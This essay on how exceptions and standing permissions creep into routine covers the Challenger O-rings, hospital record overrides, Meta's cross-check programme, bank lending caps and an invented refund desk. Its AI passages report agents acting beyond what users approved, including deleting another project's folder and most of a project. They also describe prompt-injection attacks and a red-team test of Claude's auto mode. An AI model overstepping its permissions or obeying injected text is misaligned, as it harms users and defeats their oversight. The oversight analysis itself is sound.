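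Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design didn't allow for any damage, but the team responsible investigated, concluded that the seal had enough margin and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When damage appeared again, the team started from that judgement, and each safe landing seemed to confirm it. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for the flights that followed.

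Vaughan found that the people involved had largely followed the safety rules. They documented the damage, reported it in formal reviews before each flight, and issued waivers through the official procedure. Over the years, however, their shared view of how much damage was normal had changed. Vaughan had begun her research suspecting, as many did, that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken the rules, but she came to reject that explanation. In her account, schedule pressure shaped what everyone regarded as reasonable, and no one made a calculated gamble with the crew's lives.

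The presidential commission that investigated the accident judged the managers more harshly, finding that they had waived constraints at the expense of flight safety. The two views are partly compatible, since a waiver can follow procedure and still be a serious mistake.

In the process Vaughan describes, every exception has its paperwork, so an auditor who looks for broken rules may find nothing. All 400 exceptions at the refund desk might have a stated reason and an authorised approver. To see the change, the auditor would have to compare this year's reasons with the ones that reviewers accepted and rejected in the baseline week. Popular versions of the idea often leave out this point, which is Vaughan's main one. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) describes organisations that get away with ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards until the attitude becomes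 part of their culture. An auditor could detect ignored protocols by looking for broken rules.

### Why the absence of harm is weak evidence

If each exception independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that n exceptions cause none is 0.99ⁿ. For 50 exceptions this is about 60%, so a practice with this risk will more likely than not have caused no harm after 50 uses.

| Exceptions without harm | Probability if the risk is 1% each | Probability if the risk is 0.1% each | Highest risk still compatible with the record (95% limit) |
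|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 26% |
| 50 | 60% | 95% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 0.6% |

Fifty exceptions without harm are only 1.6 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should now put the probability of the lower one at 61%. It would take about 510 exceptions without harm to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the lower risk.

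The shuttle's record was no more informative. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttles had completed 24 missions before Challenger's last flight. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of flying 24 missions without losing a shuttle.

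Each reviewer also sees only a small share of the desk's exceptions. If fifty reviewers share the 400 weekly exceptions equally, each grants 50 in about six weeks. If each exception has a 1% risk of causing harm, about 30 of the reviewers would have had no harmful exceptions in that time, although the desk as a whole would have had about 25.

People also discover some harm late or never. If the desk discovers only 40% of harmful refunds within four weeks, a reviewer who looks back at 50 exceptions from a month ago has an 82% chance of seeing no recorded harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 reports about agents misusing files, found that, among cases where the reports showed whether the user had noticed the harm, about 10% of users had noticed only later and 8% had remained unaware. The true shares are probably higher, because harm that no one has found goes unreported.

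The size of the harm matters as well as its probability. Suppose each exception saves $20 in staff time but has a 1% chance of leading to a $5,000 fraud. On average, 50 exceptions save $1,000 and cost $2,500 in fraud. But there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 leads to fraud, in which case the desk sees only the saving.

Near misses can warn people of a problem before any harm occurs, but people can also mistake them for reassurance. In one case, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which tests had shown it would fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. At the refund desk, a near miss might be an over-limit refund that staff cancelled just before the money went to a fraudster. If the shop counted it as harmless because no money was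 lost, it would repeat NASA's error.

### Exceptional access to patient records

Exceptions have been routine in hospital computer systems for decades. Hospitals usually restrict access to patient records by job role but let staff override the restriction, because refusing access could endanger a patient. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, explains that care is too unpredictable for strict rules to cover every legitimate need.

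*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Checking the log for misuse was infeasible because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative.

According to *My Notes*, a reader's summary of research on hospital access control, Rostad and Edsberg found heavy use of a mechanism called "actualization", which a very large share of staff could invoke by giving a reason. Staff wrote the reason in their own words only 8% of the time and otherwise picked one from a list. Emergency access, a separate mechanism, was too rare to analyse, probably because few staff were able to use it.

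*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives figures from a Norwegian study that may be the same one. About 12,300 staff, or 45% of users, had authorised themselves to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records. These figures show how widely the practice had spread among staff and patients, but the share of individual accesses that depended on it could be far smaller. If staff opened each record 20 times and authorised themselves at random in only 3.4% of those openings, half of all records would still have been opened this way at least once.

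Portuguese law allows only certain specialists to see genetic information. From May 2009, the system at a hospital in Porto showed other staff a warning when they tried to open a genetic report, and they had to give a reason to continue. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, compares the logs from before and after the change.

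| | Nov 2007 – Apr 2009, no warning | May 2009 – Dec 2012, warning |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised staff opened a report | 159 | 567 |
| Other staff opened a report | 842 | 3,071 |
| Other staff gave up at the warning | – | 2,537 |
| Other staff's share of all openings | 84% | 84% |

The warning stopped 45% of the attempts by unauthorised staff, but these staff still accounted for the same share of the reports opened. In 93% of the stopped attempts the user closed the window, and Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether some of these users then restarted and tried again.

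The reasons staff gave had also become routine. They chose a preset reason claiming urgency in 40% of overrides, and one claiming that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group in 27%. Of the three people who used the override most, one claimed urgency almost every time, another chose the authorised-group reason all 131 times, and the third typed 124 times that they had requested the patient's exam. A repeated reason can still be true, because a doctor who orders many genetic tests would have to keep giving the same one.

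### Standing permissions for AI agents

One click on an AI agent's approval prompt can turn a single exception into a standing permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. A user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt offered to run the editing command once, or to run it and not ask again about that type of command. With the second choice, the user also approves later edits to other files without having seen them.

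Anthropic published figures on such permissions for Claude Code in August 2026. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets certain shell commands (text instructions to the computer) run without asking. Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule has in effect approved almost any command. In addition, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

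The share of users with a handmade rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. This doesn't necessarily mean that users were becoming more careless, because a saved rule stays until someone deletes it, so the share can keep rising while habits stay the same. About half of users still had no rule, and the share would grow at this rate if only 2% of them wrote one each week.

The vendor's figures count people who have a rule and sessions that start without checks, but don't show how many risky actions went through as a result. Some users may bypass the checks only on a spare machine where an agent can do little damage. Switching to auto mode suspends the broadest rules, which apply again if the user leaves that mode.

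In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) looked at why people grant such permissions. Of their 16 participants, 13 said they use "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and 9 of the 16 participants used AI agents daily. Even in a random sample, 13 out of 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 54% to 96%.

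When the same people used a conventional prompt in the experiment, they chose "Always Allow" in only 13.3% of decisions. People may behave more carefully while researchers are watching. The two figures also measure different things, because one click on "Always Allow" stops all later prompts for that tool and can cover many more actions than a click on "Allow Once".

Li and colleagues built an alternative, ConLeash, which offers narrower permissions, such as searching files in only one folder. Participants using it chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions. An action outside the agreed boundary triggers a new prompt, so frequent lasting permissions are less worrying if each one is narrow.

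They also replayed 50 real working sessions from six developers to see what broad permissions let through. In 291 of 1,435 actions, about one in five, the agent went beyond what the developer had originally approved. In one session, an agent working in one project's folder later deleted another project's folder. Standing permissions for a whole tool flagged none of the 291, because they allow every use of that tool. Claude Code's auto mode flagged 6, and ConLeash flagged 278.

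The comparison favours ConLeash because its creators defined what counted as going too far. They acknowledge that auto mode has a different purpose, which is to judge whether an action is dangerous in itself. An action that goes beyond an earlier approval is also not necessarily harmful, since the developer may have been happy with the result.

The 290 reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* include cases in which a convenience ended in harm. One user of the programming tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The study also describes software that confines agents to a restricted area, called a sandbox, and asks to rerun a command outside it whenever the sandbox blocks the command. These repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off.

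These reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them are issues posted on the software site GitHub. They include 158 confirmed incidents, and the rest are demonstrated attacks or weaknesses with no known harm. Like the study's counts of automatic approval, they can't show how often a standing permission leads to damage.

### The argument that AI use repeats the pattern

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in 2025 that companies are normalising deviance in their use of AI. His main concern is prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions. Language models don't follow their users' instructions reliably, especially when an attacker interferes, yet companies let the models' output trigger actions with serious consequences. This usually goes well, and companies lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last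 time". In Rehberger's view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for strong security.

If an attack is possible, a clean record is even less informative than the calculation above suggests. That calculation assumes the same 1% risk each time, but an attacker can wait until an agent has access to something valuable, so a thousand days without an incident may only mean that nobody has tried yet.

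Companies can also commission attacks rather than rely on uneventful use. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. This is better evidence than a year without incidents, but it has limits. If one counts only the 72 scenarios, because repeated tries at the same scenario are not independent tests, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% for attacks of that kind. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would tailor them to the current one.

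Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, applies the same idea to the people who approve an agent's actions. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports an interview he gave to *The Register* in 2026. He compares reviewers to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually miss a real emergency. He says people asked to approve one action after another do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one.

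Amazon's alternative is to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for everything it does, whether or not anyone approved each step. Each agent has its own identity, so the log records which employee it acted for. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which the software narrows for each task. The Next Web reports no data on whether this works better, and Amazon sells the computing services that many agents run on. Naming a responsible person doesn't stop that person from gradually widening an agent's permissions after several months without incident.

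Brandwine's nurses also differ from Vaughan's engineers, who examined the damaged O-rings after each flight and argued about them in meetings. The engineers were paying attention, but their standard for acceptable damage shifted. A programmer who clicks through prompts without reading them resembles the nurses, and fewer or clearer prompts might help. A manager who reviews six uneventful months and then lets an agent issue refunds unchecked resembles the engineers, and fewer prompts would not correct that manager's reasoning.

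### When frequent exceptions mean the rule is wrong

Many safety researchers would warn against treating every frequent exception as a decline in standards. Erik Hollnagel and others distinguish *work as imagined*, which is what the people who wrote a rule expected, from *work as done*, which is what people do when faced with missing staff, unusual cases and conflicting demands. On this view, people often depart from a rule because the work would otherwise stop, and a large number of exceptions shows where the rule doesn't fit. Enforcing the rule more strictly could then do more harm than the exceptions.

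The hospital studies partly support this. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons staff gave were a useful starting point for designing access that needed no exception. According to *My Notes*, they suggested that ordinary access rights cover several of the preset reasons. But they also concluded that too many people could use the exception.

In Porto, unauthorised staff accounted for 84% of openings before the warning existed, so that share can't be the result of exceptions gradually weakening the restriction. It suggests that the legal rule had never matched the hospital's practice. Ferreira and colleagues raise this possibility but don't claim to have settled it, because they can't tell from the logs whether each person needed the report.

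A bad rule and a falling standard both produce many exceptions, so the number of exceptions can't show which is the cause. O-ring damage became common, but the original requirement that the rings stay intact was still right. Checking the stated reasons against independent records gives more useful evidence. In Porto, users justified 525 overrides by saying that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the exam. The hospital could compare these explanations with its records of who ordered each test. If they matched, the restriction was keeping doctors from results they had asked for, but if many didn't, staff had learned which explanation would open the file.

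Fabbri and LeFevre automated this kind of check in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). Their software looks for a recorded fact that would explain why someone opened a patient's file, such as an appointment with that person, and leaves the unexplained cases for people to examine. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the software could explain over 94% of accesses. That figure covers all accesses, and exceptions are probably harder to explain. The University of Michigan's health system recorded more than 4 million log entries in a single week, so if 6% were unexplained, people would have about 240,000 to examine. An explanation also doesn't prove that an access was proper, because a doctor with an appointment can still read more of the file than the visit requires.

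The refund desk can also have auditors recheck a random sample of exceptions. In the baseline week, 30 of the 100 exceptions were wrong, compared with 3% of routine approvals. If the spending limit has become too low because prices have risen, and the 300 additional exceptions are as sound as routine approvals, about 39 of the 400 exceptions would be wrong, or 10%. If reviewers were instead granting more exceptions of the same quality as in the baseline week, 120 would be wrong, or 30%. A sample of 100 would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart. If reviewers had also started to accept weaker reasons, more than 30% would be wrong.

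This test fails if the auditors have absorbed the new standard too. To guard against that, the desk can remove the dates and mix in over-limit proposals from the baseline week, including some that reviewers rejected at the time. If auditors now approve most of those rejected proposals on the same evidence, the standard has moved. They would then have to identify a change since that week, such as in prices or the shop's policy, that makes the new standard better.

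A sample of 100 also can't show whether the limit prevents a rare but very large loss. To find out, the desk has to ask what the rule was meant to prevent and test for that danger directly, for example by having staff pose as fraudsters and claim refunds above the limit.

Both explanations can be true of the same rule. Auditors might find that exceptions for lost parcels are almost always justified, but that 40% of those for long-standing customers are wrong. In that case, the limit is too low for lost parcels, and a customer's loyalty has become an excuse for not checking the claim.

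## Keeping count of exceptions and limiting them

The refund desk can separate well-founded exceptions for lost parcels from doubtful ones for long-standing customers only if someone recorded the reason for each. The decision record has a field for this, but each record covers only one refund. A standing permission can cover thousands of refunds and remain in force after the person who asked for it has left the job. The desk therefore also needs an *exception register*, a list with one entry for each exception or standing permission. Staff keep each entry up to date until the exception or permission ends.

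### The exception register

Here are three invented entries for the desk, whose spending limit is $200.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set aside | Spending limit | Spending limit | Customer must send a photograph of the damage |
| Reason | Courier confirmed that the parcel was lost | Customer for more than five years | Photo upload page is out of order |
| Requester | AI system | Sales manager | Team leader |
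| Approver | Reviewer 14 | Desk manager | Desk manager |
| Scope | One refund of $260 | Refunds up to $500 for these customers | Refunds under $50 |
| Expiry date | None, single payment | 10 June | 27 March |
| Outcome | Courier reimbursed the shop | Auditors rechecked 20 refunds and found 8 wrong | No audit yet |
| Renewals | – | 2 | 0 |

Software can copy most of the first entry from the decision record, so the reviewer only has to type the reason. The second entry needs more thought because the scope and the expiry date determine how much damage a bad permission can do. If the scope were "long-standing customers", with no maximum amount, the permission would cover a $5,000 refund too.

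Cognitive World's *AI Governance needs an exception ledger, not another approval committee* proposes a similar record for AI workflows and usefully adds the name of the person who has to fix the cause. The people who can change the process would meet every week and look for entries with a common cause. Ten exceptions that result from the same missing customer field, for example, are a single design problem. The author, Gleb Tsipursky, runs an AI consultancy and presents no results from organisations that have tried this. He also defines an exception more broadly, as any case that the system can't safely complete without a person's judgement or correction. His definition would probably include the 300 proposals that reviewers rejected in the later week, so counts based on it would not be comparable with the desk's.

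### What to calculate from the register

Suppose that 100 over-limit refunds went through under standing permissions in the later week, in addition to the 400 exceptions that reviewers granted. Together with the 600 over-limit proposals that reviewers had to decide, those 100 refunds make 700 eligible cases.

| Measure | One year later | What a high or rising figure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions per eligible case | 500 of 700 (71%) | People set the rule aside more readily |
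| Repeat rate: exceptions for a customer who had another in the past six months | 150 of 500 (30%) | The same problem keeps returning, or some customers have learned what to ask for |
| Share renewed, among standing permissions that reached their expiry date this quarter | 36 of 40 (90%) | Renewal has become a formality |
| Median age of standing permissions in force | 8 months | Permissions outlive their reasons |
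| Concentration by requester | Sales manager's requests account for 100 of 500 (20%) | One person's or department's needs drive the exceptions |
| Concentration by approver | 3 of 50 reviewers granted 240 of 400 (60%) | Some reviewers are more lenient, or get different cases |
| Share granted by standing permission | 100 of 500 (20%) | Fewer exceptions receive individual attention |

Exceptions per eligible case have hardly risen from 67% in the baseline week, so most of the growth in exceptions comes from the AI system proposing more over-limit refunds.

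If all fifty reviewers had behaved alike and received similar cases, the three reviewers who approved the most exceptions would have granted about 6% of them. Before anyone accuses these three of leniency, the desk should check whether it sends them the hardest complaints.

The share renewed determines how long permissions really last. If staff create g standing permissions a week, each runs for T weeks, and they renew a share r of those that expire, the number in force eventually settles at

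g × T / (1 − r).

If the desk grants one new permission a week, each for a term of 13 weeks, it would have 13 in force if it renewed none. If it renewed 90% of them each time they expired, it would eventually have 130, and the average permission would last two and a half years. The median age would rise only slowly as permissions accumulated, and a burst of new ones can lower it even if nobody has removed an old one.

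Counting exceptions also understates their financial effect when they involve large amounts. If 5% of the desk's refunds are exceptions, and the average exception is $300 while the average ordinary refund is $40, exceptions account for about 28% of the money refunded. The register should include the amount of each exception so that the desk can report both percentages.

### Growth too slow to notice

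The number of exceptions reviewers granted rose from 100 to 400 a week over 52 weeks. If the growth was steady, the count rose by about 2.7% a week (4^(1/52) − 1). Chance alone typically moves a weekly count of 100 by about 10%, so in the first few weeks the count would still fall from one week to the next about 42% of the time.

As with the approval rate, a fixed limit makes the growth visible. If the limit is 130, three standard deviations above the baseline, the expected count crosses it in week 10 (100 × 1.027¹⁰ ≈ 131). By then exceptions have risen by less than a third, and the desk can still look into the cause before they double in week 26.

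### Exceptions that nobody records

A register contains only the exceptions that people recognise and choose to enter. For some rules, software can find the rest. The desk can search the payments ledger for any refund above $200 that has no entry in the register, and for orders on which two smaller refunds add up to more than $200.

Other rules require judgement, such as whether a photograph really shows damage. The auditors who recheck 200 routine approvals each week can also check whether each refund broke a rule without a recorded exception. If they find four such cases in their sample of the later week's 9,300 routine approvals, the estimate is 2%, or about 186 unrecorded exceptions that week. With so few cases, the 95% range runs from about 50 to 470.

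This estimate helps the desk avoid mistaking a fall in recorded exceptions for a fall in all exceptions. If recorded exceptions dropped from 500 to 300 while unrecorded ones rose from 186 to 372, the total would have fallen only from 686 to 672. One week's sample would contain about four unrecorded exceptions before the change and eight after it, which is too small a difference to rely on. Eight weeks of samples would contain about 32 before and 64 after, and the desk could be confident that more exceptions were going unrecorded.

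The count can also fall because someone changes the definition. Suppose half of the 500 exceptions concern lost parcels, and a manager reclassifies these as "standard claims". The next week's register shows 250 exceptions, but the shop pays the same refunds. To avoid this confusion, the desk can apply the old definition alongside the new one for a couple of months. It can also chart a figure that doesn't depend on the label, such as the number of refunds above $200.

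### A cap on the total in bank lending

US bank regulators have combined these elements (a register, a definition and a cap) in one set of rules since the early 1990s. Their guidelines on real-estate lending limit the *loan-to-value ratio*, the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, sets the limit at 65% for raw land, 75% for land development, 80% for commercial and multifamily construction, and 85% for the construction of one- to four-family homes and for improved property. It sets no limit for mortgages on owner-occupied homes, but a bank should require mortgage insurance or other suitable security when the ratio is 90% or higher.

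A bank may exceed the limits for an individual loan if other facts support it. According to the Federal Reserve, these can include the borrower's credit score or debt relative to income. The bank should keep a written justification in the permanent loan file, identify the loan in its records, and report the total of these loans to its board of directors at least every quarter. The total should not exceed 100% of the bank's total capital, the funds available to absorb losses. Within that total, these loans on property other than one- to four-family homes should not exceed 30% of capital. Supervisors look more closely at a bank as it approaches either limit.

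A bank with $200 million of capital could therefore hold up to $200 million of over-limit loans, of which at most $60 million could be for offices, farms, land and the like. Suppose it lends $4 million against raw land worth $5 million. The loan is 80% of the land's value, which puts it $750,000 above the 65% limit, but the whole $4 million counts towards the cap. Once the borrower has paid the loan down to $3.25 million, the bank can stop counting it.

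The cap limits a risk that loan officers can't see from a single application. Each exception may be well justified, but a fall in property prices would hurt many of these loans at once. The current text gives no calculation behind the 100% and 30% figures, so they are best read as cautious round numbers. Under the guidelines, a large volume of exceptions to a bank's own lending policy can mean either that its lending standards have weakened or that the policy needs revising, and examiners have to find out which.

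A bank's ratio of over-limit loans to capital depends on which loans count and how capital is measured. The guidelines exclude nine kinds of transaction, including loans with sufficient government guarantees and loans that the bank will promptly sell without keeping the risk. The regulator of national banks had to clarify in a bulletin that home loans at 90% or more without suitable security belong in the total (OCC, 1999). Another bank regulator, the FDIC, replaced total capital for the banks it supervises with a core measure called tier 1 capital plus the allowance for credit losses, because some small banks no longer had to calculate total capital (FDIC, 2021). If a bank had $200 million of over-limit loans and $200 million of total capital, and the new measure came to $190 million, its ratio would rise from 100% to 105% without any new loans.

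The refund desk can't copy the rule exactly. A bank can cap the amount outstanding because a loan stays on the books for years, but a refund is gone once the shop has paid it. The desk would instead cap the money it pays out in exceptions each week and, separately, the number of standing permissions in force. It could set the weekly cap according to the loss it is willing to bear. If 30% of the money paid out in exceptions goes to invalid claims and the shop accepts a loss of $15,000 a week, the cap is $50,000, or about 167 exceptions at $300 each.

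Once the desk reaches its cap, it could require a senior manager's approval for each further exception instead of refusing them all. Anthropic uses a related limit in Claude Code's auto mode, although it counts blocked actions, not exceptions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

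### Meta's cross-check programme

Meta's cross-check is a well-documented case of special treatment that spread widely. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) says the company built it to avoid wrongly removing posts from Facebook and Instagram. R Street Institute's *Cross-Checking Cross Check* says a list meant for high-profile accounts grew to include millions of people. A confidential company review in 2019 found the favouritism widespread and "not publicly defensible", according to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*. The practice became public in 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents.

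Meta then asked the Oversight Board, an independent body that it funds, for advice. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* appeared in December 2022. Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post if it appeared to break the rules, but a post by a user on a cross-check list stayed up during as many as five successive reviews. Decisions took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for users in the United States. One took 222 days. In the best-known example, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta blamed a backlog. It admitted that the normal penalty would have been to disable the account, but it had only removed the content.

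The lists lacked several of the controls described above. One employee could add an account without anyone else reviewing the decision. Entries generally expired after a year, but those for politicians and governments had no default expiry. The Oversight Board also found that Meta had chosen accounts largely for business reasons, and that one criterion was the seniority of the executive who would have to deal with a mistake. People in the United States and Canada made up 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the content reviewed through the lists.

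Meta also had automatic exemptions, which it called "technical corrections". Each prevented enforcement of one rule against one account, and Meta applied them about a thousand times a day. In the past, different teams gave the same account different exemptions without coordinating, and some accounts ended up exempt from many rules at once, which Meta described as inadvertent. A register sorted by account would have shown the overlap, which no team could see in its own list.

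Meta judged the programme mainly by its *overturn rate*, the share of posts that the extra reviews found acceptable. The rate ranged from 30% to 90% in different periods. At 30%, seven in ten of the posts that Meta had left up during review turned out to break its rules. But a high rate isn't clear evidence of success, because reviewers may be more lenient towards important users. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it checked whether the final decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones.

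The Board made 32 recommendations. Among other things, it wanted two people from different teams to approve each addition, a review of every entry at least yearly, removal of accounts that repeatedly break the rules, and public labels on the accounts of politicians and business partners. Meta accepted many of the recommendations at least in part. It said it already audited most entries yearly, but kept a three-year cycle for a small group that includes former officials. It said repeated violations could prompt an earlier audit but would not be enough on their own to remove an account. It declined to require a second approver because this would take staff away from urgent cases, and refused to label accounts because it said attackers might target them. It also promised to publish the number of accounts with technical corrections every year and to search for accidental exemptions.

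The programme still exists, though Meta renamed the list-based part Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how they could extend the programme to more users. Meta then invested more in a separate system, Dynamic Multi Review, in which several reviewers check certain content before a final decision. This could make treatment fairer because the system selects posts by features such as how widely they have spread rather than by who wrote them. Meta's reply to the Board doesn't give the length of its lists, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the lists have become shorter.

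The Board had to rely largely on what Meta chose to disclose. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions and never provided the names on the lists. The findings about controls are still fairly strong, because most of them come from Meta's own descriptions of its practice.

### The costs of counting and capping

If the desk documents 400 exceptions a week at three minutes each, the register takes 20 hours, about half of one employee's time. The desk can reduce this by having software fill in the known fields and by asking for a full explanation only above a certain amount. Requiring a second approver takes more staff time, and Meta reasonably objects that urgent cases would suffer. A compromise would be to grant urgent exceptions immediately for a few days and have a second person decide whether they continue.

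Capping exceptions can do more harm than requiring paperwork for them. Suppose the desk allowed reviewers only 130 exceptions a week and refused the other 270 regardless of merit. If 30% of the exceptions were wrong, the cap would stop 81 bad refunds and deny 189 customers a justified one. If only 10% were wrong, it would stop 27 bad refunds and deny 243 justified ones. At 80 exceptions a day, a first-come, first-served quota would run out on Tuesday, so a customer's chances would depend on the day the complaint arrived.

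Any target for the count also gives staff a reason to hide exceptions. A reviewer who expects trouble over a $260 refund can split it into two payments of $130, or record a lost parcel as a damaged one. Cognitive World suggests that if staff record no exceptions but still spend a lot of time correcting the AI system's work, either the definition is too narrow or people don't feel free to report. It also argues against aiming for zero exceptions, because unusual cases will always arise. The desk can reduce the incentive to hide exceptions by using the count to decide when to investigate and keeping it out of bonuses and individual appraisals.

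### Expiry, removal or a new rule

Expiry suits an exception made for a temporary reason. The permission to skip the photograph should end when the upload page works again, and setting an expiry date one week ahead makes someone check whether it does. An exception can also expire after an event. Meta gives the example of an Olympic athlete whom it added to its lists for the Tokyo Games and could remove soon after the Games.

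Expiry works only if permissions lapse by default and someone has to make a fresh case to renew them. If approvers renew 90% of permissions, the desk should check whether they read the requests at all. Staggering the expiry dates helps, because a manager who faces 130 renewals on one day will probably approve them in bulk. Each renewal request should state how often people used the permission and what auditors found when they rechecked a sample of those uses.

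The desk should remove a permission before its expiry date if the reason for it no longer applies, if nobody will take responsibility for it, or if it causes too many mistakes. The five-year-customer permission causes too many mistakes, since auditors found 8 of 20 refunds wrong. Even allowing for the small sample, the true error rate is probably at least 19%, far above the 3% for routine approvals. Without the permission, reviewers could still help a loyal customer, but they would again have to explain why that customer's refund is justified.

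If an exception is frequent and nearly always right, the rule should be changed. The lending guidelines, for example, exclude some transactions, so a bank doesn't have to treat a government-guaranteed loan as an exception if the guarantee covers at least the part of the loan above the limit. The desk could similarly raise its limit to $300 for lost parcels if the courier has confirmed the loss. The person responsible for the spending limit should make that decision, not the reviewers or the manager whose exception count would fall as a result. The register should show the date of the change so that nobody mistakes the drop in exceptions for stricter review.

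A new rule also needs monitoring. If reviewers soon grant many exceptions above $300 as well, the desk should find out why before it raises the limit again.

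## From a warning signal to a change in the operation

Approvals and exceptions at the refund desk have risen together, and someone has to find out why and decide what to change. Many organisations have no procedure for this. At the NIST workshops, an attendee told Rao and colleagues it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### An order of investigation

The desk can test five possible causes, starting with those that are cheapest to check.

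| Possible cause | Test | Finding that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording error | Match payments and incoming complaints to decision records | The ledger shows fewer payments above the limit than the log shows exceptions |
| Case mix | Recalculate both rates with the baseline proportions of complaints | Both rates return to about their old levels |
| AI system | Run the earlier and current versions on the same complaints | The two versions make different proposals |
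| Reviewers | Repeat last year's seeded cases | Reviewers approve more of the bad proposals than they did then |
| Rule or its reading | Check the policy versions, and have reviewers decide last year's over-limit proposals again without dates | A new policy took effect when the figures moved, or reviewers grant proposals they once rejected |

Each test relies on the ones before it. If the log is wrong, every later comparison is wrong too, and reviewers' verdicts are hard to interpret until the desk knows whether the complaints and proposals have changed. The desk should run all five tests even if an early one finds a cause, because several causes can act together.

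It helps to split the proposals at the $200 spending limit before testing anything.

| | Baseline week | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Over-limit proposals | 150 | 600 |
| – granted as exceptions | 100 (67%) | 400 (67%) |
| Ordinary proposals | 9,850 | 9,400 |
| – approved | 9,200 (93.4%) | 9,300 (98.9%) |
| – rejected | 650 (6.6%) | 100 (1.1%) |

Reviewers approve the same share of over-limit proposals as before but receive four times as many. Among ordinary refunds, rejections have fallen from 650 to 100. The desk needs to explain both changes, which may have different causes. The desk and the results below are invented.

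A recording error could produce both increases. Suppose a reviewer cuts a proposed refund from $260 to $180, and a new form stores this as an approval of $260. The log then counts an exception that never happened, but the payments ledger would show the $180 payment. At the desk, the ledger shows 500 payments above $200, which match the 400 exceptions and the 100 refunds that went through under standing permissions. The ledger can't confirm rejections, so staff also match incoming complaints to decision records. They find that no records are missing, so the increases are real.

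**Case mix.** Complaints about orders worth more than $200 have risen from 1,000 to 1,200 a week. In the baseline week, the AI system proposed an over-limit refund for 15% of them. At that rate it would now propose 180 a week, so the rise in complaints accounts for only 30 of the 450 extra over-limit proposals. Adjusting the ordinary refunds for the mix of products barely changes their approval rate.

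**AI system.** The vendor still offers the earlier version, so the desk runs both versions on both weeks' complaints about orders above $200.

| Over-limit refunds proposed | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline week's 1,000 complaints | 150 | 480 |
| Later week's 1,200 complaints | 180 | 600 |

The update accounts for 330 to 420 of the 450 extra proposals, depending on which week's complaints the desk uses for the comparison. Auditors also grade both versions' proposals on 500 saved complaints about cheaper orders, without knowing which version made each proposal. They find 46 bad proposals from the earlier version and 18 from the current one. The update has therefore improved ordinary proposals but also greatly increased the number of over-limit proposals.

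**Reviewers.** The seeded cases show that reviewers now miss more bad proposals, whereas better proposals alone could explain the fall in ordinary rejections. Reviewers approved 15 of 50 seeded bad proposals last year and 35 of 50 similar ones this year. If they now miss 70% of errors and reject only bad proposals, their 100 rejections imply about 333 bad ordinary proposals a week, or 3.5%. This is close to the 18 in 500 (3.6%) that the auditors found.

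Reviewers approve about 233 of those 333, compared with about 279 in the baseline week. An audit of 200 approvals would typically find five errors instead of six, which would not reveal that review had weakened. But if a later update made ordinary proposals as bad as they used to be, reviewers would approve about 620 wrong proposals a week.

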